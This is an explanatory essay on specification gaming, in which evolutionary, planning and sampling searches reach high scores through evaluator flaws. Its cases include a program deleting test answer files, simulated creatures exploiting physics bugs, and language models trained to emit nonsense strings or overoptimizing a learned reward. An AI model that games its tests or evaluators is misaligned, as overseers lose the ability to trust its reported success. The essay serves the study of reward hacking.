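# Loophole finding by evolutionary and other non-neural search, and whether it shows that gaming is generic

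## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In work published in 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks for speed over the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that his early creatures grew tall and rigid and scored highly for speed by falling over.

Since the 1980s, software that searches for good designs, programs or plans has often reached high scores in ways its designers did not want. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many of the best-known recent cases come from neural networks that learn from rewards. The older cases come from very different methods, which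 raises the question of whether gaming is specific to particular techniques or results from selecting on a score in general.

### The loop that the methods share

A search is any procedure that generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to decide what to try next or what to keep. A candidate is one thing the search tries, such as a circuit, a program, a body shape, a plan or a set of numbers inside a neural network.

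An evolutionary algorithm applies the cycle to a population. It copies candidates, changes the copies at random, and uses a scoring rule, the fitness function, to determine which of them are copied again. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that needs a stable gait. An engineer might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, then breed from the controllers that went farthest in the hope that some of their offspring will go farther still. Over many generations the distances grow. The cycle uses only the distance and contains no description of walking. Some digital evolution has no fitness function, and the environment determines which programs spread. Programs compete for processor time or storage space, and those that copy themselves successfully fill the population. Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution itself.

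Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. GenProg uses it to repair software, starting from a buggy program and a suite of user-written tests. It produces altered versions of the program, runs each version on the tests and counts the passes. The more tests a version passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.

Random sampling simplifies the cycle further. *Neural Thickets* (2026) introduces RandOpt, a procedure that makes many copies of a trained neural network and adds random noise to each copy's weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. It scores every copy on a set of training problems and keeps the best few, which then answer new questions by majority vote. RandOpt has no "repeat" step, but it still selects for whatever raises the score.

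Evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms for numerical problems, can begin with exactly the same random noise. The difference lies in the use of the scores, as *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explains: RandOpt keeps the top networks, while an evolution strategy combines all the scores into one step. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues use this update:

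θ(new) = θ(old) + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

Here θ is the full list of weights, N is the number of altered copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, and α is the step size. Zₙ is the number of standard deviations by which copy n scored above or below the average. The update moves the weights towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. Each copy counts in proportion to its distance from the average, rather than being simply kept or discarded. Bayesian optimization instead fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next candidate by weighing the predicted score against the uncertainty of the prediction.

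A planner, which searches a written model of the world, looks unlike any of these because it breeds nothing and may use no randomness. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) gives the example of a postal service that must deliver two parcels in two cities, using three cars and a truck. The model lists every position that a parcel or vehicle can occupy, where each one starts, and the goal of getting the first parcel to location G and the other to location E. It also lists operators, which are the actions the model allows, each with preconditions and effects. For example, car 1 can load the first parcel at location C only if both are there, and the effect is that the parcel is in the car.

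Fast Downward starts from the initial state and generates new states by applying the operators whose preconditions hold. A heuristic, a rough estimate computed from a simplified version of the problem, supplies the score and steers the search towards promising states. The search continues until it reaches a state in which the goal holds. The candidate is a plan, and whether it works depends only on the model. Helmert assumes that every segment of road costs the same to travel and concedes that this is not very realistic. If the modeller had made a worse simplification and left out the condition that car 1 must be at C, a plan could load the parcel from the other side of the city, and every step would still be valid in the model.

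### Evaluator, flaw and exploit

The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate into a score: the scoring rule, the simulator or laboratory where the candidate runs, and the code that runs the test. The intended goal is what the designers wanted. A flaw, or loophole, is a place where the evaluator gives a high score to something that misses the intended goal. An exploit is a candidate that scores high because of a flaw. Gaming occurs when a search settles on an exploit.

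Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot-arm experiment in which it is clear what each of these terms refers to. The designers wanted a red Lego block to end up on top of a blue one. Their evaluator measured the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. That height goes up when the red block sits on the blue one, but the flaw is that it also goes up when the red block lies upside down on the table. Turning the block over is much easier than lifting and placing it, and the arm learned to turn it over.

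Here, "gaming" implies no intention or understanding. On his web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims describes outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating", but neither a random change to the length of a block nor the rule that keeps the fastest creatures has an aim. Lehman and colleagues put "outsmarting" in quotation marks and state that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality.

Whether a surprising candidate counts as an exploit depends on the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, move 37, an unconventional and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They admit that nobody has an objective way to tell the two types of solution apart. Both solutions scored well, so someone has to judge the candidate against the purpose of the exercise. A researcher who only wants to know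 whether an algorithm can maximize a given number may even welcome the flipped block as a sign of the algorithm's strength.

### Where a flaw can sit

The Lego reward was a faulty scoring rule because the height of one face is a poor proxy for whether a block is stacked. The physics and the measurement were not the problem.

In other cases the fault lies in the world where the candidate runs. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. They trace such cases to a wrong assumption about the domain, which they argue can also occur outside simulators. The designers of a traffic-routing system, for example, might implicitly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs. When candidates run on physical equipment, the laboratory takes the place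 of the simulator, and Lehman and colleagues say that digital evolution has exploited hardware bugs as well as software bugs.

The test code can also be flawed. In a program-repair experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the test compared each program's output with a correct answer in a text file. One candidate program deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test code then gave perfect scores to that program and every other candidate.

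The location of a flaw determines what a repair has to change. A better formula for comparing two outputs would not have helped if the candidate program could still delete the file with the correct output. Krakovna and colleagues treat this kind of tampering as a separate problem from reward design, because designers commonly assume that a system's actions cannot affect its own task specification. They consider this assumption sound for a system in a sandboxed simulator but not for one that acts in the real world. The case of the deleted files falls between the two, because the candidate was a small program in a laboratory experiment but ran where it could reach the evaluator's files.

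### The search method and the thing searched

A search is non-neural if it does not itself run on a neural network, even if the candidates it adjusts are neural networks. By this definition, Sims's search was non-neural because he used an evolutionary algorithm to produce his creatures, although small neural networks controlled their joints. The search by Qiu and colleagues is also non-neural because it applies an evolution strategy to language models with billions of weights.

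AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is an evolutionary search that uses a neural network. It keeps the high-scoring programs, as genetic programming does, but a language model writes the changes. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who worked with AlphaEvolve, reward hacks are a frequent failure in its experiments and can be particularly ingenious because a language model writes the mutations. If that is right, the component that generates candidates affects which flaws a search can reach, even when the selection step is ordinary.

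Discussions of gaming often don't distinguish deep learning from reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains both. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to pick up patterns from large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Many of the famous game-playing systems combine the two, but each can exist without the other. Reinforcement learning is a search in the sense used above, because the agent generates attempts, the reward scores them, and training then makes them more or less likely.

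 An evolutionary algorithm needs less: some way to alter a candidate, and a score.

### Two claims of different strength

The conditional claim is that any search that selects strongly for a high score tends to settle on exploiting a flaw if the search can reach that flaw and exploiting it scores higher than the intended solution.

The broad claim is this: any strong search, in practice, will game almost any evaluator that people write.

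The claim depends on three conditions, each of which can fail. First, the flaw must be reachable, meaning that the search would, in its normal course, generate a candidate that uses it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a stronger search can reach more flaws. Second, using the flaw must score higher than the best intended solution the search can find. Third, the search must select hard, meaning that small differences in score decide which candidates survive, over enough candidates for those differences to add up. When all three conditions hold, the conclusion nearly follows from what selection is, and the interesting part of the claim is that it applies to any search.

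The broad claim also requires that nearly every evaluator people write contains a flaw that a strong search can reach and that yields a higher score than doing the task as intended. Analyzing the search loop cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how often such flaws occur. Collections of striking cases, such as those of Lehman and colleagues and of Dharna and colleagues, are only indirect evidence of that frequency.

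If gaming were peculiar to neural networks or to reinforcement learning, a designer could avoid it by choosing another method. Qiu and colleagues come close to this position. They write that reinforcement learning has "an inherent tendency to hack the reward function", and they present evolution strategies as less prone to it. Their evidence comes from training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to answer questions more briefly. The reward was R = −|len(y) − len(s)|, where len counts characters, y is the model's answer and s is the shortest correct answer. This reward has an obvious flaw, because a wrong answer of the right length earns the maximum reward.

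Models trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, sometimes ended up answering with short strings of nonsense symbols when Qiu and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero or close to it. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy reached a comparable reward with no penalty and produced no such answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an evolution strategy in effect optimizes a whole neighbourhood of weights, and that the weights near a hacked solution seldom score well.

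Even if that explanation is correct, the conditional claim still holds. Nonsense answers would score lower once the score is averaged over a neighbourhood, and the claim does not cover flaws that score lower. A flaw with a broad neighbourhood of high scores would be a harder test. One task on one model, with four runs per setting, is also weak evidence for a general difference between methods. The wider comparison warrants caution too, since Qiu and colleagues reported a large lead in accuracy for evolution strategies on an arithmetic puzzle, whereas *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports the two methods within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other on task performance. That result concerns accuracy rather than gaming, so it does not overturn the one about nonsense symbols.

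Other experiments count against blaming reinforcement learning alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews work in which researchers optimized language models against a learned approximation of a more trusted score. As optimization continued, the trusted score rose and then fell, both with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. Selection among random samples was therefore enough to produce the decline. But a neural network wrote the answers and another scored them, so these experiments cannot show whether gaming needs a neural network at some stage. That can be tested with evolved circuits, repaired programs and planners.

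## How a search without understanding reaches a loophole

### Blind sampling

Suppose that exploits make up a fraction p of all the candidates a search could generate, and that the search draws candidates at random, each draw independent of the others. One draw misses the exploits with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one draw is an exploit is therefore

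P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, a search of 1,000 candidates finds an exploit about 1% of the time. A designer who ran that search once and inspected the results would probably see nothing wrong. The chance rises to 63% with 100,000 candidates and to over 99.99% with 1,000,000, even though the three searches use the same evaluator and differ only in the number of candidates.

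Sometimes an exploit and an intended solution both get the top score, for example when two programs pass every test. If exploits make up a fraction p of the candidates and intended solutions a fraction q, a search that stops at its first success ends on an exploit with probability p/(p + q). If p is 1 in 100,000 and q is 1 in 1,000,000, that probability is 10/11. A larger budget does not improve these odds, because the evaluator gives both the same score. Researchers in program repair have measured both fractions, with wrong patches as the exploits and right patches as the intended solutions.

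In an evolutionary algorithm, the exploit also has to spread after it appears. If it leaves 10% more copies than its rivals in each generation, its share of the population grows from 1 in 1,000 to one half in about 73 generations. If it leaves twice as many, the same growth takes about 10 generations. Chance can still wipe out a single early copy, which is one reason weak selection sometimes loses an exploit that strong selection would keep.

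### Steps that raise the score

Blind sampling is impractical for finding an exploit with many parts. Suppose the exploit needs ten steps, and a random change produces each step once in 100 tries. A blind search has to hit all ten at once, which takes about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, tries. A computer that tested a million candidates per second would need about three million years.

If every step raises the score, the search can keep each one when it appears and then look for the next. Each step then takes about 100 tries on average, so all ten take about 1,000.

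Designers write fitness functions to get this saving. Lehman and colleagues describe these functions as funnels that direct the search, but a funnel can also direct it to an exploit. Sims's falling creatures were probably easy to reach in this way, because a slightly taller body picks up slightly more speed as it topples.

When the intermediate steps don't raise the score, the saving in tries disappears. A candidate with nine of the ten steps gets the same score as a candidate with none, so selection cannot favour it. Some steps may still accumulate by luck, but random changes can undo them just as freely. If a step lowers the score, selection removes it. When only some steps are rewarded individually, the longest unrewarded stretch accounts for nearly all of the tries. For example, if three of the ten steps raise the score only when they occur together, those three take about 1,000,000 tries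 and the other seven take about 700.

The same arithmetic applies to the intended solution, which may require a longer run of unrewarded steps than the exploit. In that case, the search reaches the exploit first, even if the intended solution would have scored higher.

A search can cross such a stretch if it selects for something other than the final goal. Lehman and colleagues give an example from Picbreeder, a website where users breed images by choosing which ones become parents. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding from an image that resembled an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. He soon bred a recognizable car. A fitness function that rewarded resemblance to a car would probably have discarded the alien face early on. The episode led Stanley to devise novelty search, an algorithm that has no explicit objective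 and selects whatever differs most from earlier results. So a search that climbs the score will have difficulty reaching a flaw that lies behind unrewarded steps, but other searches may still find it by chance.

### How much of the search space a solution fills

The fractions p and q are the shares of all possible candidates that each kind of solution makes up. A robot experiment from around 2000 suggests how much these shares can matter. In a well-known textbook design by Valentino Braitenberg, a two-wheeled robot steers towards a lamp because its left light sensor drives the right wheel and its right sensor drives the left. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, tested what an evolutionary algorithm would produce for the same task, using eight small robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle.

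The candidates were neural networks with only four weights, although the search itself was non-neural. Each weight was a whole number from −8 to 7, which gives 16⁴ = 65,536 possible settings. Each robot had an "energy" count that rose when it reached the lamp. Robots with more energy broadcast their weights to their neighbours more often and accepted their neighbours' weights less often, so successful settings spread through the group without a central computer.

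In many runs the robots converged on looping. A looping robot always turns in the same direction and reaches the lamp by tightening or widening its curve according to the light. Braitenberg's design takes a more direct path, swaying slightly left and right. Watson and colleagues tuned a version of it by hand as a benchmark. Over six runs of each, the evolved robots reached the lamp somewhat more often than the hand-tuned ones, but the difference was just short of the usual 95% standard in the researchers' own test (a probability of 0.935).

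Lehman, Watson and colleagues attribute the result to how much of the search space each solution occupies. They report that an extremely large part of the space produces spinning, while the Braitenberg solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a relatively tiny part. The 2002 paper more cautiously lists this as one of several possible reasons, including that looping may survive random changes better and that it seemed to perform better. The robots read their light sensors only at intervals, and the hand-built design missed the lamp if it drove too fast, whereas looping worked at higher speeds.

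Counting the settings supports the volume explanation. The network's only input is which of the two sensors is receiving more light, so each setting fixes two turning directions, one for each case. About 70% of the 65,536 settings turn the robot the same way in both cases, which makes it loop, and about 10% turn it towards the brighter side in both. Looping settings are therefore about seven times as common, though the comparison is rough because many settings in each group would never reach the lamp.

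Spinning was a valid solution rather than gaming, because Watson and colleagues wanted robots that reached the light, and these robots did. The case is relevant because the search did not favour the design a human engineer would think of first. An exploit that fills a large region of the search space has the same advantage over an intended solution that needs delicate balance. A large region also helps a solution last, because a randomly altered copy of a candidate in the middle of it usually still works. Size can favour the intended solution too, which is how Qiu and colleagues explained the absence of nonsense answers in their models.

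### Selecting for error

Most evaluators are slightly wrong about every candidate, quite apart from any exploit. Write

score = value + error

where the value is what the designers want and the error is whatever the evaluator adds or subtracts. Suppose that value and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A high score is then as likely to come from one as from the other, and a candidate's expected true value is half its score. (If the variances differ, the share is the variance of the value divided by the sum of the two variances.)

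Now the designers pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner scores about 4.58, so its expected true value is about 2.29. This is lower than the expected value of the truly best candidate, about 3.24, but still far higher than that of a random pick.

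Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the winning one is too high on average, because picking the highest favours options whose errors happened to be positive. With three options of equal value and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, it is too high by about 2.

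Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The decision maker still picks the best option 73% of the time with this spacing, so the curse affects expectations more than it affects the choice.

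Their remedy is to use Bayesian statistics to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. In the example of the 1,000 candidates, this halves every score, which makes the forecast of the winner's value unbiased, but the same candidate still wins. The ranking changes only if the evaluator is noisier about some candidates than about others and the designers know which.

When errors are normally distributed, selecting from more candidates keeps helping. The best of 1,000 candidates has an expected true value of about 2.29, and the best of 1,000,000 has one of about 3.44. This changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution.

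*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online essay, explains why. (Goodhart's law is often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".) Under a normal distribution, values become rarer very quickly as they get further from the mean. Of the draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. The most likely way to score 6 is therefore to have 3 of value and 3 of error, which is about 8,000 times as likely as 0 of value and 6 of error. In the essay's heavy-tailed example, the probability of a value or error of size x is proportional to exp(−√|x|). A score of 6 that is all error is then almost three times as likely as an even split, and for a score of 100 the ratio is about 60. An extreme winning score therefore comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If the error has the heavier tail, the score nearly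 always comes from error, and the winner's expected value falls back to that of a random candidate.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through several combinations of distributions for value and error. When the value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the winner's value rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls sharply to where it would have been with no selection. For errors of this kind, the paper estimates that if score and value have a correlation of 0.99, one should keep at least the top 14% of candidates, and that safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In another case, where both value and error have heavy tails, the damage appears only when the search keeps about 1 candidate in 4 million.

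A rare exploit has a similar effect at the budgets a real search uses. Suppose that, in the earlier normal example, 1 candidate in 100,000 triggers a flaw that adds 10 to its score but is otherwise typical. The winner's expected true value, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is then as follows.

| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's value without the flaw | Winner's value with the flaw |
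|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With the flaw in place, trying a thousand times as many candidates cuts the winner's value by more than half.

These models mostly assume that the error is independent of the value, and several replies to *When is Goodhart catastrophic* object that this is implausible. A designer chooses a score because it works on ordinary candidates, but it may fail completely on strange ones, so the size of the error depends on the kind of candidate. For example, a program that passes a sorting test by returning an empty list has a large error because it does no sorting.

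The result can be worse without this assumption. Suppose the evaluator measures most candidates exactly, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for those whose value lies between −1 and 1. An extreme score then almost certainly belongs to one of these candidates, so the winner's value won't exceed about 1 however hard the search selects. If the evaluator were equally noisy for every candidate, harder selection would keep raising the winner's value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs an example in which the error tends to be larger for worse candidates, and the highest scores go to the candidates with the lowest value.

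El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an error that comes from a wrong model of a user. A simple program recommends content, represented by a single number, and adjusts it over 100 rounds according to whether the user asks for more or less. The search chooses only the step size, which sets how large the adjustments are. The evaluator underestimates how far the user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random. Across these, the score and the true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the step size with the highest score achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. They warn that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about practice, but it does show that blind sampling over a single number can select a very bad option.

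### The conditions, and how often they hold

The calculations make the three conditions of the conditional claim more exact:

- An exploit is within reach of blind sampling when n × p is around 1 or more. For stepwise selection, the budget has to cover the longest stretch of steps that earn nothing.
- The exploit has to outscore only what the search has found by then. If it ties with the intended solution, the outcome depends on which of them the search comes across more easily.
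- Selection has to be firm enough that chance does not lose the exploit after it appears.

None of the conditions involves neural networks or gradients, the slopes that most network training follows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise expect harmful over-optimization to be possible for essentially any algorithm that changes a complex environment, "even without machine learning". The search method still matters, because two searches scored by the same evaluator can have very different values of p.

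The derivation does not establish how often real evaluators meet the conditions. The value of 1 in 100,000, the ten steps and the bonus of 10 points were all assumptions. Pure theory cannot supply the frequency either. The no-free-lunch theorems, for instance, average over all possible scoring rules, and people do not write scoring rules at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined reward models, the neural networks that score a language model's answers during training, and found their scores consistent with light-tailed error, which is mildly reassuring. The paper adds that heavy tails are common in real-world applications, so future sources of reward may have heavier-tailed error. Simulators and test suites go wrong for other reasons, such as bugs and missing cases, and a single bug can produce an enormous error in an evaluator that is otherwise accurate.

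## Artificial evolution in simulators: faulty scores and faulty physics

An evolutionary algorithm can test thousands of candidates in a simulator without anyone building them, and many of the recorded cases of gaming come from such experiments. Published papers rarely mention gaming, because researchers usually fix the fault and report the experiment that finally worked. Lehman and colleagues therefore asked experimenters for first-hand accounts, which supply most of the cases below.

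### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

Sims's tall creatures fell over under correctly simulated gravity, but the score rewarded falling. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. If a rigid tower topples and its base stays put, its centre ends up half the tower's height to one side, so a tower H metres tall averages H/20 metres per second. Doubling the height doubles the score, and no joint has to move. Walking scores much less until several joints push in a workable order.

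Sims kept the same score but delayed the measurement. He ran each creature without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass had stopped sinking, and only then started to record its speed, so a tower would already have fallen. After this change, runs of 50 to 100 generations produced creatures that crawled, hopped and shuffled. Sims also bred creatures to compete for control of a cube, and some again grew very tall and fell on the cube before their opponents could reach it. This is less clearly an exploit, because the contest was about controlling the cube and they did control it.

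Peter Krcah, using a different simulator, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest, so that a motionless tower earned nothing.

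Under the new rule, some creatures scored nearly ten times higher than before. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and when Krcah watched them he saw that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. Each creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the somersault counted as a very high jump.

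Krcah's second rule stopped the tower he had seen from scoring well, but it still measured one particular block. A rule that measured whichever part was lowest at each moment would have given the somersault almost no score, because the head was near the ground while the foot was in the air. Sims seems to have scored jumping this way, but his creatures reached high scores through a bug in the collision code instead.

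A score can also go wrong by omitting a limit that every expert takes for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved designs for a system of lenses. An earlier paper had used a non-evolutionary optimizer to identify two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer had a similar problem when he tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. His fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how well the waves line up. The layouts with the best scores were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with even the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. Very different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, so a good match does not guarantee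 a plausible layout.

More careful measurement of the same quantity would not have helped in either case. Lehman and colleagues point out that experts often do not think to exclude a solution they would consider ridiculous. The choice of search method also seems to matter, since the earlier optimizer had apparently worked on the same problem without finding the thick lens.

### Physics that supplied free energy

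Sims scored his swimmers by their speed through simulated water. His first simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way to compute motion in small time steps. It assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant until the next step. This worked well for typical motion, but some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulating error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

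A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity, h the length of a time step, and ω the rate at which it oscillates, in radians per second. Euler's method computes

x(new) = x + hv

v(new) = v − hω²x

The energy, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). After substituting the new values, the terms that contain xv cancel, which leaves

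E(new) = E × (1 + (ωh)²)

A real frictionless spring keeps its energy constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step, whatever its position or speed. If ωh is 0.1, one full oscillation takes about 63 steps and the energy grows by 1% per step. The spring has 2.7 times its original energy after 100 steps and about 21,000 times after 1,000 steps.

If the same spring oscillates ten times more slowly, the gain is a hundred times smaller, or about 1% over 100 steps, so the fault could go unnoticed in ordinary motion. Creatures with small parts and fast movements would gain more from it, because a lighter weight on the same spring oscillates faster. The joints of Sims's creatures acted much like such springs, since each one pushed back when it reached the end of its range. A swimming creature is far more complicated than one spring, so the formula shows only the kind of error involved.

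Sims later used a more accurate Runge–Kutta method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when the error grows. For the spring above, with ωh at 0.1, the classical Runge–Kutta method changes the energy by only about one part in 72 million per step.

Sims's creatures also exploited bugs other than integration errors. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the collision code threw the creature into the air. Other creatures moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles, because the simulator did not conserve momentum properly. Sims concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. This comes close to the claim that gaming is generic, though it concerns only bugs that a simulator already has. According to Lehman and colleagues, once Sims had patched the bugs, his creatures evolved many ways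 of moving that broke no physical law.

In soft-robot experiments by Nick Cheney and colleagues, a robot's body could affect the accuracy of the simulation that tested it. The robots were made of small cells, and to save computing time the simulator based the length of its time step on the number of cells. It treated large bodies as less stable and simulated them in finer steps. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, which the simulator therefore ran in coarse steps. The bottom cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

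If the upward push acts like a spring of stiffness k, a cell that has sunk to depth d receives energy ½kd². The depth it can reach before the simulator detects contact is roughly its speed multiplied by the time step, so doubling the time step can quadruple the energy. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

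In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players train robot characters by evolution and are encouraged to put up walls for the robots to walk around. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them climb straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

### Numbers the model could not handle

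In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. The score favoured a smooth stop with low forces on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

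Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the simulator. Some controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store when the hook caught the cable, and the stored number rolled over to zero, like an odometer. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to a brake that would have destroyed the aircraft. Gradually increasing the braking force would have lowered the score until the number overflowed. The search probably found the overflow so quickly because some randomly generated controllers braked hard enough to cause it. Feldt later drew on the episode in proposals for using evolution to test software.

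William Punch and a group of physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model assigned them a very low energy.

A formula in common use, the Buckingham potential, shows how a respectable model can behave like this. It gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as

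V(r) = A × exp(−Br) − C/r⁶

The term with A is the repulsion between the atoms and the term with C is the attraction. The formula works at normal distances between atoms. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion never exceeds A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. A physicist who uses the formula only at normal distances has no reason to notice this.

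Punch's collaborators changed their model so that atoms could no longer overlap. The next search again found very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration. The "well-tested" model had been tested only on arrangements that physicists considered, and an unrestricted search spends much of its time on other arrangements.

### A bug in Q*bert

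Researchers can also use other people's software as a simulator. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple type of evolution strategy, known since the 1970s, to train neural networks on eight Atari games. In each round, the algorithm made 798 noisy copies of a network with about 1.7 million weights, played one game with each copy and took a weighted average of the best 50. Each copy's score was the number of points it earned in the game.

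In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, the evolution strategy found two unusual ways to score. One network repeatedly lured an enemy to the edge and jumped off, so that the enemy followed and died. Accounts differ on why it could keep doing this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one, which would mean the game's rules worked as written. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life.

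The other network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score kept rising, reaching nearly a million by the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best at around 24,000. The original developers had not known of the bug, but they had worked on a different version of the game.

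Even this exploit was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the trained network 30 times with slightly different starts, and 22 games ended with a low score. The average was 263,242, which is consistent with eight games scoring near a million and 22 scoring poorly. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues report an outright bug in only one of the eight games. The results from the other games are useful because most collections of exploits omit the runs in which nothing strange happened. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on mediocre play rather than an exploit. The submarine dived to the bottom and fired left and right until its oxygen ran out, which scored higher than random play, and the search seldom found anything better. Eight games are too few to estimate how common exploitable bugs are, and the runs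 were short, so longer ones might have found more.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted high scores on a standard benchmark, and they list the discovery of the bug among their contributions. But someone who wanted a network that plays Q*bert well would have to reject a network that relies on the bug.

### Patterns in the test

An experiment with a sensible score and accurate physics can still fail if the test follows a pattern. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

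The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had just been right. Ellefsen and colleagues solved the problem by randomizing the order. If food and poison are equally likely at every turn, a network that alternates does no better than guessing.

In a contest, a program can score well by exploiting flaws in its opponents. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move to an extremely distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

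Charles Ofria repaired his experiment several times. He wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, become robust when mutations are frequent. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and therefore copied themselves faster, and Ofria wanted to keep this advantage out of the results. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. This should have kept copying rates level, and at first it did, but later they began to rise.

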